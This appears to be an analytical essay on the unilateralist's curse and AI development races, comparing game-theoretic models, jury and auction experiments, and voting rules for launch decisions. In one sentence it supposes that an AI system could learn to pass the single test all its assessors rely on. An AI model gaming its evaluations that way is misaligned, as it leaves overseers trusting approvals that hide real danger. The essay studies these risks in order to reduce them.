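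If the paper is bad, each scientist has a 25% chance of receiving a misleading signal and, after receiving one, a 14.5% chance of acting on it. The chance that at least one of the fifteen writes the paper is 1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.145)^15, or about 43%.

| How the fifteen scientists decide | A bad paper appears | A good paper never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own signal | 98.7% | almost never |
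| Each randomizes, as in the equilibrium | 43% | 18% |
| One of them decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| They take a majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rationality helps a good deal, but fifteen rational scientists who can't talk to each other still do worse overall than one scientist deciding for everyone. Averaged over good and bad papers, they err about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for the single scientist. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved that the best strategy identical agents can all follow without communicating is an equilibrium, but added that they could well do better with different roles. Someone would have to assign those roles beforehand.

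The equilibrium is also fragile. Armstrong shows that when it involves randomizing, a single agent can change her own probabilities without affecting the expected outcome. If one scientist always wrote the paper on a good signal while the others kept to 14.5%, the group would do no worse on average. She therefore has no reason to keep to 14.5% herself, but if all fifteen always wrote the paper on a good signal, a bad paper would appear 98.7% of the time.

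A higher threshold makes a bad paper less likely, but it also makes a good one less likely. If the scientists required at least a 70% chance that the paper was good, a bad one would appear only about 12% of the time, but they would fail to write a good one about 67% of the time.

Adding scientists hardly changes the result in this model. With the threshold back at 50%, a bad paper appears about 44% of the time with three scientists and 42% of the time with a huge number. In the 2016 model, careful agents do better as their numbers grow, because one agent's estimate can be high enough to outweigh the silence of any number of colleagues. A signal that is only 75% accurate can't be that strong. AI developers are probably closer to the scientists with weak signals, since passing a set of safety tests is seldom overwhelming evidence that a system is safe.

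The post suggests that Bostrom and colleagues were perhaps too generous to write that "the unilateralist curse is lifted" among rational agents. This criticism seems a little unfair, because the sentence is about agents who know one another's estimates. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents can't disagree if they start from the same beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions and rationality. Fifteen scientists who compared their signals would meet these conditions. Any of them could still publish alone, but they would all reach the same verdict, which would be wrong only 1.7% of the time.

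### Do people reason this way?

The mathematics in the post comes from work on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. One juror can block a conviction, much as one scientist can disclose what the others keep secret. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, which is evidence of guilt. She may therefore vote to convict as well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that requiring unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

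People do sometimes vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) gave groups of three or six people a similar problem. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but group decisions less well. This is good evidence for the objection, since the subjects seem to have considered what the others' votes would imply.

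Experiments on buying and selling are less encouraging. In a game that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman ran in 1994, a buyer makes one bid for a company. The company is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller, but only the seller knows its value. The seller, played by a computer, accepts any bid at or above the company's value to the seller. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) compares the bids with two predictions, one for buyers who consider what acceptance implies about the company's value and one for buyers who ignore it.

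| Range of values to the seller | Best bid | Bid that ignores what acceptance implies | Average actual bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 | $3.78 |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 | $0.74 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.03 |

In the top row, a bid of $3.78 earns the buyer an average profit of just 18 cents when the seller accepts it, even though the average company is worth $5.63 to the buyer. The seller accepts only if the company is worth $3.78 or less to the seller, and those companies are worth $3.96 to the buyer on average.

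Buyers bid too little in the middle row, so eagerness to win can't be the whole explanation for their overbidding elsewhere. Buyers who neglect what acceptance implies should make both errors. The buyers in the experiment also knew how the computer would respond, so they can't have been misreading a human opponent.

People learn to avoid the curse only slowly. Cohen and Li report that construction managers who bid for real contracts did no better than students in a laboratory auction. In another experiment, two bidders each saw half of an object's value, and the equilibrium bid for someone who saw $1.50 was $3.00. The fitted bidding rules suggest that inexperienced subjects bid about $4.34 and experienced ones about $4.00, so experience closed only a quarter of the gap. The economists who tested the managers thought the curse would be strongest in new markets and those where participants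 come and go. A developer deciding whether to release an unfamiliar kind of AI system has even less chance to learn from repetition.

Firms that bid repeatedly with their own money may do better. The LessWrong post cites a 2003 study of federal auctions by Hendricks and others, which it says found impressively rational behavior. That seems to conflict with the earlier finding that most of the active bidders for Gulf of Mexico leases would have gained by bidding less. Even if the 2003 study is right, it shows what companies can learn when they bear their own losses, which unilateralists mostly don't do.

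*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments that directly studied unilateral decisions, where any one of several people can impose an event on everyone, and all share a goal but have different information. Some of the experiments were scenario studies with elected policymakers and doctors.

Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation written for a course, recreates one of the experiments. A prize is in box A or box B, with equal probability. Each player privately gets a hint and is told how reliable it is, from 51% to 100%. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. The simulation uses thresholds fitted to the players' actual choices. In a group of three, players required a hint about 76% reliable before insisting on B, close to the best threshold of about 75%. In a group of fifty, the best threshold is about 97%, but the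 fitted one is only 77%.

If all fifty used the lower threshold, at least one would wrongly insist on box B in more than 90% of the rounds when the prize was in A. With the higher threshold, this would happen in about 5% of those rounds. Baldava approximated these thresholds from Lewis and colleagues' data, so they are less reliable than published results. If they are roughly right, people are cautious about acting alone but hardly more cautious when many others could act. That caution would protect a small group much better than a large one.

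### When nobody knows how many others could act

An AI developer usually can't count the others who could release a similar system, because some of them work in secret, but a rough guess is still useful. Suppose ten careful developers could release a system worth −1, but each believes that only four could and uses the threshold for four. At least one would release it 20.6% of the time, compared with 5.9% if they used the right count and 82.2% if they made no adjustment. If each believed that only one other developer could release it, the figure would be about 47%.

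Overestimating how many developers could act also leads to mistakes. If only two could act but each used the threshold for ten, they would fail to release a system worth +1 about 48% of the time, compared with 10% if they used the right number. A developer who is unsure of the number therefore has to consider which mistake would be worse. If a release could cause irreversible harm and a delay would do little harm, it makes sense to guess high.

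One developer that is aware of the curse can reduce the risk only slightly by itself. If one of five developers decided never to release the harmful system while the other four remained naive, the chance that somebody released it would fall only from 57.8% to 49.9%. The other four would have to adjust too, and a developer reasoning privately cannot ensure that they do.

Other developers' silence is also hard to interpret. They may have studied the system and decided against releasing it, or they may be unable to build it or not have thought of it. Only a deliberate decision not to release it is evidence of danger. Even several such decisions may be little more evidence than one if the developers all relied on the same tests. The developer that reaches a capability first can learn nothing from the others' inaction, since they have had no decision to make. It can still consider what they would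 probably do once they caught up. If they would hold back, it should ask why before going ahead.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) says that individuals often don't need to reason this carefully, because institutions catch their mistakes. He gives the example of a researcher whose software identifies a promising malaria drug but warns of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, since later trials exist to find such problems. Armstrong thinks awareness of the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. He argues that a company that can release a product to very many people at once has particular reason to distrust its first judgment, because regulators may be unable to withdraw a popular product.

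Awareness may be more useful when the question is put explicitly. Gary Charness and Dan Levin tested a version of the company game in which a card replaced the seller, and subjects still bid too much. When they presented a simple version as a choice between lotteries, with the consequences of each bid spelled out, most of the overbidding disappeared. A developer could similarly require staff in a launch review to assume that every other company able to release the system had examined it and refused, and then to say what evidence would still justify going ahead. The consequences of a launch are much harder to spell out than those of a lottery, so the benefit would probably be smaller, but the exercise takes little effort and doesn't require the company to know who its rivals are.

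## How does the curse differ from a race?

Imagining that every rival has refused to launch can help a developer that might misjudge the danger. It does nothing for a developer that is in a race, judges the danger correctly, and launches anyway because falling behind would mean losing money, influence or military power.

A race and the curse can both lead to a premature launch, but they need different remedies. Under the curse, developers want the same outcome but disagree about the facts, so better evidence should prevent the mistake. In a race, they may agree on every fact, and more evidence of danger may not stop them from launching early.

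### Teams that agree about the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

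A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. In equilibrium, each of n teams chooses

s = μ/(ne)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. To see why, consider a team that cuts its safety by a small amount, δ. Its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win gains it es. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by δ. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n.

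If every team knows every team's skill, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, the skill gap between the top two teams. The runner-up can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and this is worth doing if the leader's safety level is above Δ/e. So Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. When the top two teams are almost equal in skill, Δ is close to zero and the winner takes almost no care.

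The table gives the resulting probability of disaster for μ = 1, assuming that a leader who knows its lead is as careful as the lead allows.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

*Racing to the Precipice* reports that more teams, more enmity and more information can all raise the risk. Information can, surprisingly, raise it because teams that know they are close to their rivals take hardly any care, and the extra care of teams with a comfortable lead doesn't make up for this. All the risks are lower when skill matters more than risk-taking. With μ = 2, the figures for two teams at full enmity fall from 50% to zero and from 67% to 42%.

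In the race model, every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is, so none misjudges the risk. At zero enmity, every team chooses full safety, however many teams there are. The curse is purest in that same situation, where everyone wants the same outcome and nobody minds who brings it about. Adding developers is dangerous in both models, because it adds chances for error under the curse and pressure to cut corners in a race.

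### Which information should developers share?

Sharing evidence about safety reduces the curse, because developers who pool independent estimates rarely launch a harmful system. But the same document often also contains evidence about who is ahead, and sharing that can make a race worse. A developer that publishes a full account of its new model may correct a rival's mistake about safety and also reveal that the rival is only a month behind.

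Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager took a more favorable view of openness in a 2024 model of international technology races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best score always wins, whereas in theirs a small lead only improves the odds. Rivals still take more risks when they learn that they are close, but they have less reason to cut safety when they learn that they are far apart, and in the 2024 model this benefit usually outweighs the harm.

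On either account, news of a close race is dangerous. A developer might therefore want to publish the gap with its rivals only when it is large, but then everyone could infer from its silence that the gap was small. It would do better to commit to a disclosure rule before it knows how large the gap is.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar pattern over time in a model of two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work. Reliable monitoring slows the race while a rival is years from success, because the leader can see that it has time for safety work. Once the rival is close, the same monitoring may set off a sprint in which the slower state deploys an unsafe system to avoid losing for good.

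Developers should share test methods, failures, near misses and safeguards freely, because these help rivals estimate danger and seldom show who will finish first. They should also let others check that they are keeping any agreement to hold back. Launch dates, computing plans and the scores of unreleased models are better kept from competitors, especially when the race is close.

Dangerous capabilities are the hard case. If a developer finds that its new model can help someone make a weapon, rivals need to know what to test for and which safeguards worked. They don't need the model's score or release schedule, which an outside assessor could hold. Even a bare warning reveals that somebody has reached the capability, but that is probably worth accepting if a rival would otherwise release a similar model without testing for it.

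### When the most careful developer races hardest

In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. The system is safe with probability π and otherwise causes a ruin that costs each state D. A safe system is worth V in total, of which the follower gets a share S. The leader also pays a development cost, I. The two payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

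follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice. Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

It makes a large difference to whether deployment is worthwhile at all. Take I = 1, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 10. A state would rather lead than follow once V is above 1.25, but the leader expects to gain only if V is above 3.75. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper one goes to 26.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. (Tan's formula for the width subtracts the limits in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.)

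This result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. At V = 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower 2, so leading is better. If neither deployed, both would lose nothing. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun and each state must take its rival's acceleration as given. That may describe the last days of a race, but it leaves out the possibility that restraint by one state would change the other's plans.

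Tan then lets each state believe that its own safety work is better than its rival's. Following now looks more dangerous than leading, and the threshold becomes

(I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self

Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more willing it is to deploy first. With I = 1 and D = 5, it prefers to deploy first if V is above 0.625. The threshold falls to zero at D = 10 and to −1.25 at D = 20, so at D = 20 the state would rush to deploy even some systems that had negative value when they worked.

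Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, who have each presented their own company or country as a safer leader than the alternatives. The formula describes a different and arguably worse problem than the unilateralist's curse as Bostrom and colleagues described it in 2016, although Tan says it captures that curse.

In the 2016 model, an agent acts because it thinks the initiative is good in itself, and it would act even if it knew that everyone else would hold back. Tan's state acts because it expects its rival to act. If the rival credibly stopped, there would be no added benefit to deploying first. Greater harm makes naive agents less likely to launch an initiative, but in Tan's model greater harm (a larger D) makes the state quicker to deploy.

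Tan's state also doesn't have to be mistaken. If its system is 80% safe, the rival's is 70% safe and the rival is certain to deploy, then going first lowers the risk of ruin from 30% to 20%. By contrast, under the 2016 definition, whoever launches and creates the curse has always misjudged the common good.

This kind of race still resembles the curse, because the two states can't both have the better safety work. If five equally careful developers each have an independent 50% chance of overrating themselves, there is a 97% chance that at least one does, and the one that overrates itself most has the strongest motive to race. As in the curse, the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to be acted on, but here the estimate is of how a developer compares with the others. Outside testing of both systems would help, as it would with the ordinary curse, because it could show a developer that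 its supposed safety advantage doesn't exist.

### Is AI development a prisoner's dilemma?

People often defend racing by calling AI development a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, whatever one side does, the other does better by racing, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. If the description is right, a mutual pause is never stable, because each side would break it even if it fully trusted the other to keep it.

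Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad and how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose two states can each build a superintelligence. If the system is safe, the winner gains B and the loser loses B. If it causes a catastrophe, which has probability p, both states lose H. If neither builds, nothing changes. A state that is sure its rival will pause gains from building only if p is below B/(B + H), the same limit as for a lone developer. If H is nine times B, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when p is below 10%.

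Above the limit, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma. They argue that the usual reasons for racing (a decisive military advantage and states that put survival first) also make a race dangerous enough to become a trust dilemma.

How much trust a pause requires depends on p. If p is 20%, H is nine times B and two states that both build are equally likely to win, each should pause if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to pause. At p = 12%, that threshold rises to about 81%. A state can therefore sincerely prefer a mutual pause and still race because it isn't sure enough that its rival will pause.

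Making the technology safer can leave both states worse off in this game. If research lowers p from 12% to 9%, a state gains by building even when its rival pauses, so a mutual pause is no longer stable. Both build, and each expects to lose 0.81B, compared with nothing under a mutual pause. Shared safety research may therefore need to come with some agreement on how to use the extra safety, though this doesn't mean that developers should keep the research secret.

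*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, reaches a similar result with different assumptions. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first gets A and the second gets B, which here is the value of coming second. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and if either accelerates, each loses c. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

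Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. A shared cost of 1 then gives a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 3 gives a coordination game in which it is stable for both countries to stay at the baseline. Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases, because once one country accelerates, both incur c regardless of what the other does. As in Tan's model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate can ignore the danger when deciding whether to accelerate too.

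Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the countries do better at the baseline pace in the meantime. A country that accelerates has more to lose from retaliation when many rounds are left, which suggests an agreement made early would be more stable than one made close to AGI's arrival.

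The race model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, so the curse can't arise in it. Without that assumption, the curse and the race make each other worse. Suppose five developers would all keep to a pause if they judged the risk correctly, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it acceptable. The chance that at least one breaks the pause is 41%. The others may foresee this and race too, even though their own estimates are correct.

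*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes the assumption about who causes the danger by counting only the winner's conduct. A state that paused and still came first would be safe even if its rival had raced. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure based loosely on expert surveys, and zero if it paused. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured in units of the value of winning safely. The table gives the critical values of C for two equally capable states, calculated from the paper's formulas.

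| Conditions | States race below | States pause whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, capability nearly decides who wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty about who wins | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, capability nearly decides who wins | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two values, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above the higher value, a state pauses even if its rival races, which can't happen in the RAND model or in Tan's. A state that joins the race adds to the danger here, because it might win with an unsafe system.

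Racing can also occur when one state is weaker than the other. Suppose the weaker state would win only 12% of the time if both paused, but 38% of the time if it raced alone. At C = 2, racing is worth the risk for the weaker state, while the stronger state prefers to pause whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". Trust can't prevent it, because the weaker state would race even if it were certain that the other had paused.

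Some of their assumptions favor a pause. They assume that pausing removes all the danger and gives up none of the eventual benefit, since a state that pauses may still build a superintelligence later. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Still, the algebra is correct, and a reader who rejects the 15% can substitute another number.

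In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) revise a standard prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race raises several largely separate risks, including war, misuse and loss of control, and solving alignment would address only some of them. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt the winner could dominate everyone else. Rivals might steal its model, sabotage its data centers or stay only slightly behind.

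Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint, so racing ties with holding back if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing still gets 1 instead of 0. Because racing is never the worse choice in either case, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on their further claim that one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. If the rival is 90% likely to race when the first side races, holding back is better on these payoffs only if it lowers that probability below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and they take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

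Nobody has shown that AI development in general is a prisoner's dilemma. The label fits when a catastrophe is unlikely or mild compared with the benefit of winning, so the leaders who warn most loudly about extinction have little basis for using it. When the risk is high, distrust of rivals is a better excuse for racing, and inspection can reduce that distrust.

### Telling the two apart in a real decision

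A launch that looks reckless to outsiders may come from an honest mistake, competitive pressure, or both. Some observations fit one cause better than the other.

| Observation | Suggests the curse | Suggests a race |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals verifiably stop | The developer still wants to launch | The developer waits |
| The developer's own estimate of the risk | Below the limit it would accept without rivals | Above that limit |
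| Strong new evidence of danger | The developer changes its mind | The launch date stays the same |
| Rivals agree to share the winnings | No effect | The hurry eases |
| Who launches first | The most optimistic, whatever its position | Often a developer level with its rivals or a little behind |

Much of the evidence cited for a race also fits the curse. Tan, for instance, notes that safety researchers resigned and that in May 2024 OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. A company under competitive pressure might well cut safety work, but so might one that sincerely thought the danger was small. The departing researchers' complaint that launch schedules had taken priority over safety is better evidence of a race, though it comes from one side of a dispute.

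A slowdown after a serious accident also wouldn't prove that the earlier haste had been an honest mistake, because a race could slow too. Tan predicts that a limited disaster won't slow a race, because it only makes people think that ruin would be worse, and the severity of ruin cancels out. But an accident may also show developers that their systems are less reliable than they believed. In Tan's model, a fall in π from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the value at which a state deploys, from 1.25 to 2.5.

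Competition can also produce the error, because staff who know that a rival is about to launch have a motive to believe their own system is safe. A developer could guard against this by recording its safety estimate before it learns the rival's schedule. It could also record, before each launch, whether it would go ahead if every rival had verifiably stopped. A company that wants to launch anyway has an incentive to answer no and blame the race, so its behavior when a rival actually stops is stronger evidence than its recorded answer.

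## Which rule for deciding together works best?

When a developer would launch even if every rival stopped, it believes that its launch serves the common good. If it is wrong, a better way of deciding together might prevent the launch.

Any such method should aim to satisfy the principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should reduce their likelihood of undertaking or spoiling the initiative alone to a level that they could expect in advance to lift the curse. Bostrom and colleagues consider the curse lifted if, with everyone complying, the group should expect it to cause neither too many initiatives nor too few. They suggest three ways to achieve this.

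One rule is for developers to pool their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This works very well when their errors are independent, but they have to know who the others are, have time to talk, and hold evidence that is safe to share. Even after hearing all the same evidence, people often still disagree.

Without communicating, each member can also adjust their beliefs by supposing that everyone else has decided against the initiative.

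The last route is to defer to the group in action while keeping one's own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer outvoted on a release can still believe and argue that its system is safe, as long as it doesn't release the system. This requires less reasoning than the other routes but more self-restraint. It also keeps opinions independent. If members moved towards the group's view before voting, five votes might contain little more information than one.

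### Deferring without agreeing

Suppose everyone able to undertake the initiative leaves the decision to the tallest among them, who goes ahead if their own estimate of its value is above zero. An initiative worth −1 then goes ahead 15.9% of the time, however many people could act, compared with 57.8% when five people each decide alone.

Letting the tallest person decide doesn't select for good judgment or improve anyone's estimate. The example therefore shows that a group can avoid the unilateralist's curse just by changing who decides, without sharing evidence or reasoning better. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, it is still a poor rule, because nothing protects the group from the tallest person's errors and hardly anyone would accept it.

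"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes three more plausible norms. One is to follow existing laws or customs if everyone doing so would lift the curse. For example, after two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but publication no longer depended on a single editor's optimism. This norm works less well across borders, because if every developer obeys its own national law, the most optimistic government decides for the world.

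Another norm is to press for a majority vote among those able to act, abide by the result, and encourage others to do the same. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one overly optimistic member can't determine the outcome. An alternative is consensus, which American biologists used in the 1970s for their moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

When people can't communicate, they can imagine the vote instead and act only if they think a majority would approve. This works perfectly only if they predict one another's views correctly, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. But even bad predictions help. Suppose five agents consider the initiative worth −1, and any agent who favors it imagines majority support half the time. The chance that somebody launches it then falls from 57.8% to about 34%.

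Bostrom and colleagues expect the best norm to combine all three, in a mix that depends on which laws exist and how easily people can communicate. AI developers mostly know one another and can talk, so they can usually hold a real vote. They would have to decide how many votes a launch needs.

### How many approvals should a launch need?

The table compares the possible rules for five independent assessors whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. Harmful initiatives are worth −1 and good ones +1.

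| Approvals needed | Harmful initiative passes | Good initiative blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

The top row shows the unilateralist's curse, and the bottom row shows the spoiler case. If both mistakes are equally bad, a simple majority is best.

They are seldom equally bad. Let R be the cost of approving a harmful initiative, divided by the cost of missing a good one. If good and bad initiatives are equally common, the average loss per initiative, measured in missed benefits, is

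½ × (chance a good one is blocked + R × chance a harmful one passes)

R now represents the stakes, so the values of −1 and +1 describe only how hard the two kinds of initiative are to tell apart. At R = 100, the average loss is 1.57 under majority rule, 0.23 when four of five must agree, and 0.29 under unanimity, so the four-of-five rule is best. Unanimity prevents a few more disasters, but not enough to justify blocking more than half of all good initiatives.

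The same answer follows from the evidence each vote provides. An assessor approves a good initiative 84.1% of the time and a harmful one 15.9% of the time, so approval is 5.3 times as likely if the initiative is good. Each approval therefore multiplies the odds that it is good by 5.3, and each refusal divides them by 5.3. In a 4–1 vote, the refusal cancels one approval and leaves three, so the odds are 5.3³, or about 149 to 1.

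A group should go ahead when these odds are higher than R. At R = 100, a 4–1 vote is enough, but a 3–2 vote gives odds of only 5.3 to 1. A majority is best when R is between 1 and 5.3, four of five votes when R is between 5.3 and 149, and unanimity when R is between 149 and about 4,200, the odds given by a 5–0 vote. If R is higher than that, even unanimous approval is too weak, and the group should refuse without voting until it has better evidence.

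Li and Hai (2026) prove a general version of this result in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They also allow one kind of proposal, good or bad, to be more common than the other. If harmful initiatives are twice as common as good ones, a cost ratio of 100 has the same effect as a ratio of 200, and unanimity becomes the best rule.

All of this assumes that assessors vote only on whether the initiative is good and leave the rule to account for how bad a mistake would be. If each assessor also demands stronger evidence because a disaster would be so harmful, the group counts the same reason for caution twice. Requiring unanimity can also make assessors less careful. A safety reviewer who expects a colleague to object might approve a doubtful launch, much like the experimental jurors who voted against their own information.

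Votes also discard information, because a narrow yes counts as much as an emphatic one. If the five assessors reported their numerical estimates and approved only when the average was above 0.46, the average loss at R = 100 would be about 0.08, roughly a third of the loss under the four-of-five rule. But averaging requires assessors to report their estimates honestly, and one extreme estimate can shift an average much more than it can shift a vote count.

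Some developers already let one objection stop a release. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes safety requirements under which failing one critical check blocks deployment. A single veto makes more sense when reviewers examine different dangers than when they all answer the same question. If one reviewer finds that a model helps people make weapons, four colleagues who tested its resistance to hacking have no evidence against that finding. The paper also studies how to search a menu of possible deployments for one that everyone accepts. Requiring unanimity has less of a downside if a group can reject a full release and then agree on a narrower one.

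### When assessors make the same mistake

Any vote, even a unanimous one, is weaker evidence when voters share errors. The table shows the odds that an initiative is good after each voting result, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.5 between errors.

| Vote | Odds with independent errors | Odds with correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 5.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 4–1 | 149 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
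| 5–0 | about 4,200 to 1 | 39 to 1 |

At R = 100, a group with errors as similar as those in the right-hand column would do better to refuse everything than to approve even what all five members support. Adding more assessors of the same kind wouldn't solve this, but adding assessors who use different methods would help.

Li and Hai measured how similar the errors of AI assessors are, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions were correct. The errors of openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 on the scale used here, and repeated samples from one model were nearly identical. The right-hand column is therefore probably roughly right for a developer that asks five such models to approve a launch. People's errors may be more independent than the models' errors,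 but the tasks were also much simpler than judging a launch.

In Li and Hai's study, replacing a simple majority with the best threshold for each panel reduced losses by 15.7%. Most of the gain came from taking costs into account, and only about a fifth from allowing for shared errors. However, they tested cost ratios no higher than 4, and misjudging how independent the assessors are matters far more when a mistake could be catastrophic.

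Near-unanimous approval can even be a warning. Li and Hai show that such approval from a large panel can be weaker evidence than a divided vote if assessors' errors are more alike on bad proposals than on good ones. This could happen if a system had learned to pass the one test every assessor relied on.

### Who should vote?

Bostrom and colleagues' voting norms give a vote only to those able to undertake the initiative. They chose this group partly because it is often easy to identify, but left open whether it is the right one.

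If only companies able to build a system can vote, the result is biased towards building it. A company that thought the system too dangerous may never have acquired the computers and staff to make it, which leaves the vote to more optimistic companies.

A majority vote can be much more likely to approve a harmful system if only the developers who built it vote. Suppose a system's true value is −1, developers estimate that value once before deciding whether to build it and again before launch, and half of the variance in the second error carries over from the first. Only developers whose first estimate was positive build the system. At the second estimate, 39% of these builders approve it, compared with 15.9% of all developers. A majority of five builders would then approve it 31% of the time, compared with 3.1% for five developers chosen regardless of whether they built it. Requiring approval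 from four of the five builders would reduce the 31% to about 8%.

A vote among builders leaves out the opinions of people who considered such work and declined it. The natural correction is to add competent outsiders, who should include some of those people. Outsiders who bring their own tests would also make panel members less likely to share the same errors.

The case for including everyone affected is mainly moral. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three agents able to act favor doing so, but nearly all of the millions of people who would bear the consequences oppose it. A 2–1 vote among the agents hardly seems enough to justify acting. But most of those millions can't judge a technical safety claim, so asking them to would add noise to the decision.

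It helps to ask the two groups different questions. Assessors can estimate how likely a system is to cause a catastrophe, and the people who would bear the risk can decide, through their governments or another fair process, what probability they will accept. Expertise helps with the estimate but doesn't give anyone a special right to set the limit.

Some of those able to act might not deserve a vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations considering a geoengineering project, four of which will abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others when it won't abide by the vote itself, and excluding it might give it a reason to do so.

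However, excluding the fifth nation does not reduce the immediate danger. If approval takes three votes either way, a project worth −1 goes ahead about 17% of the time whether or not the fifth nation votes. The fifth nation acts alone whenever its own estimate is positive, and otherwise three of the other four must approve. That 17% is still much lower than 57.8%, so four nations gain a great deal by binding themselves even if the fifth refuses.

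The four could instead promise to abide by the vote only if the fifth does too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes such conditional commitments from unconditional ones. A conditional promise gives the fifth nation a stronger reason to join. But if it still refused and the four carried out their threat, all five would act alone again and the risk would return to 57.8%. Carrying out the threat would harm the four themselves, so the fifth might not believe they would do it.

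### When the evidence is itself dangerous

Outsiders often can't judge an initiative without learning what the insiders know, and that knowledge can be an information hazard. If the question is whether to publish a way of making HIV airborne, full deliberation would require explaining the method to all the voters, which amounts to publishing it.

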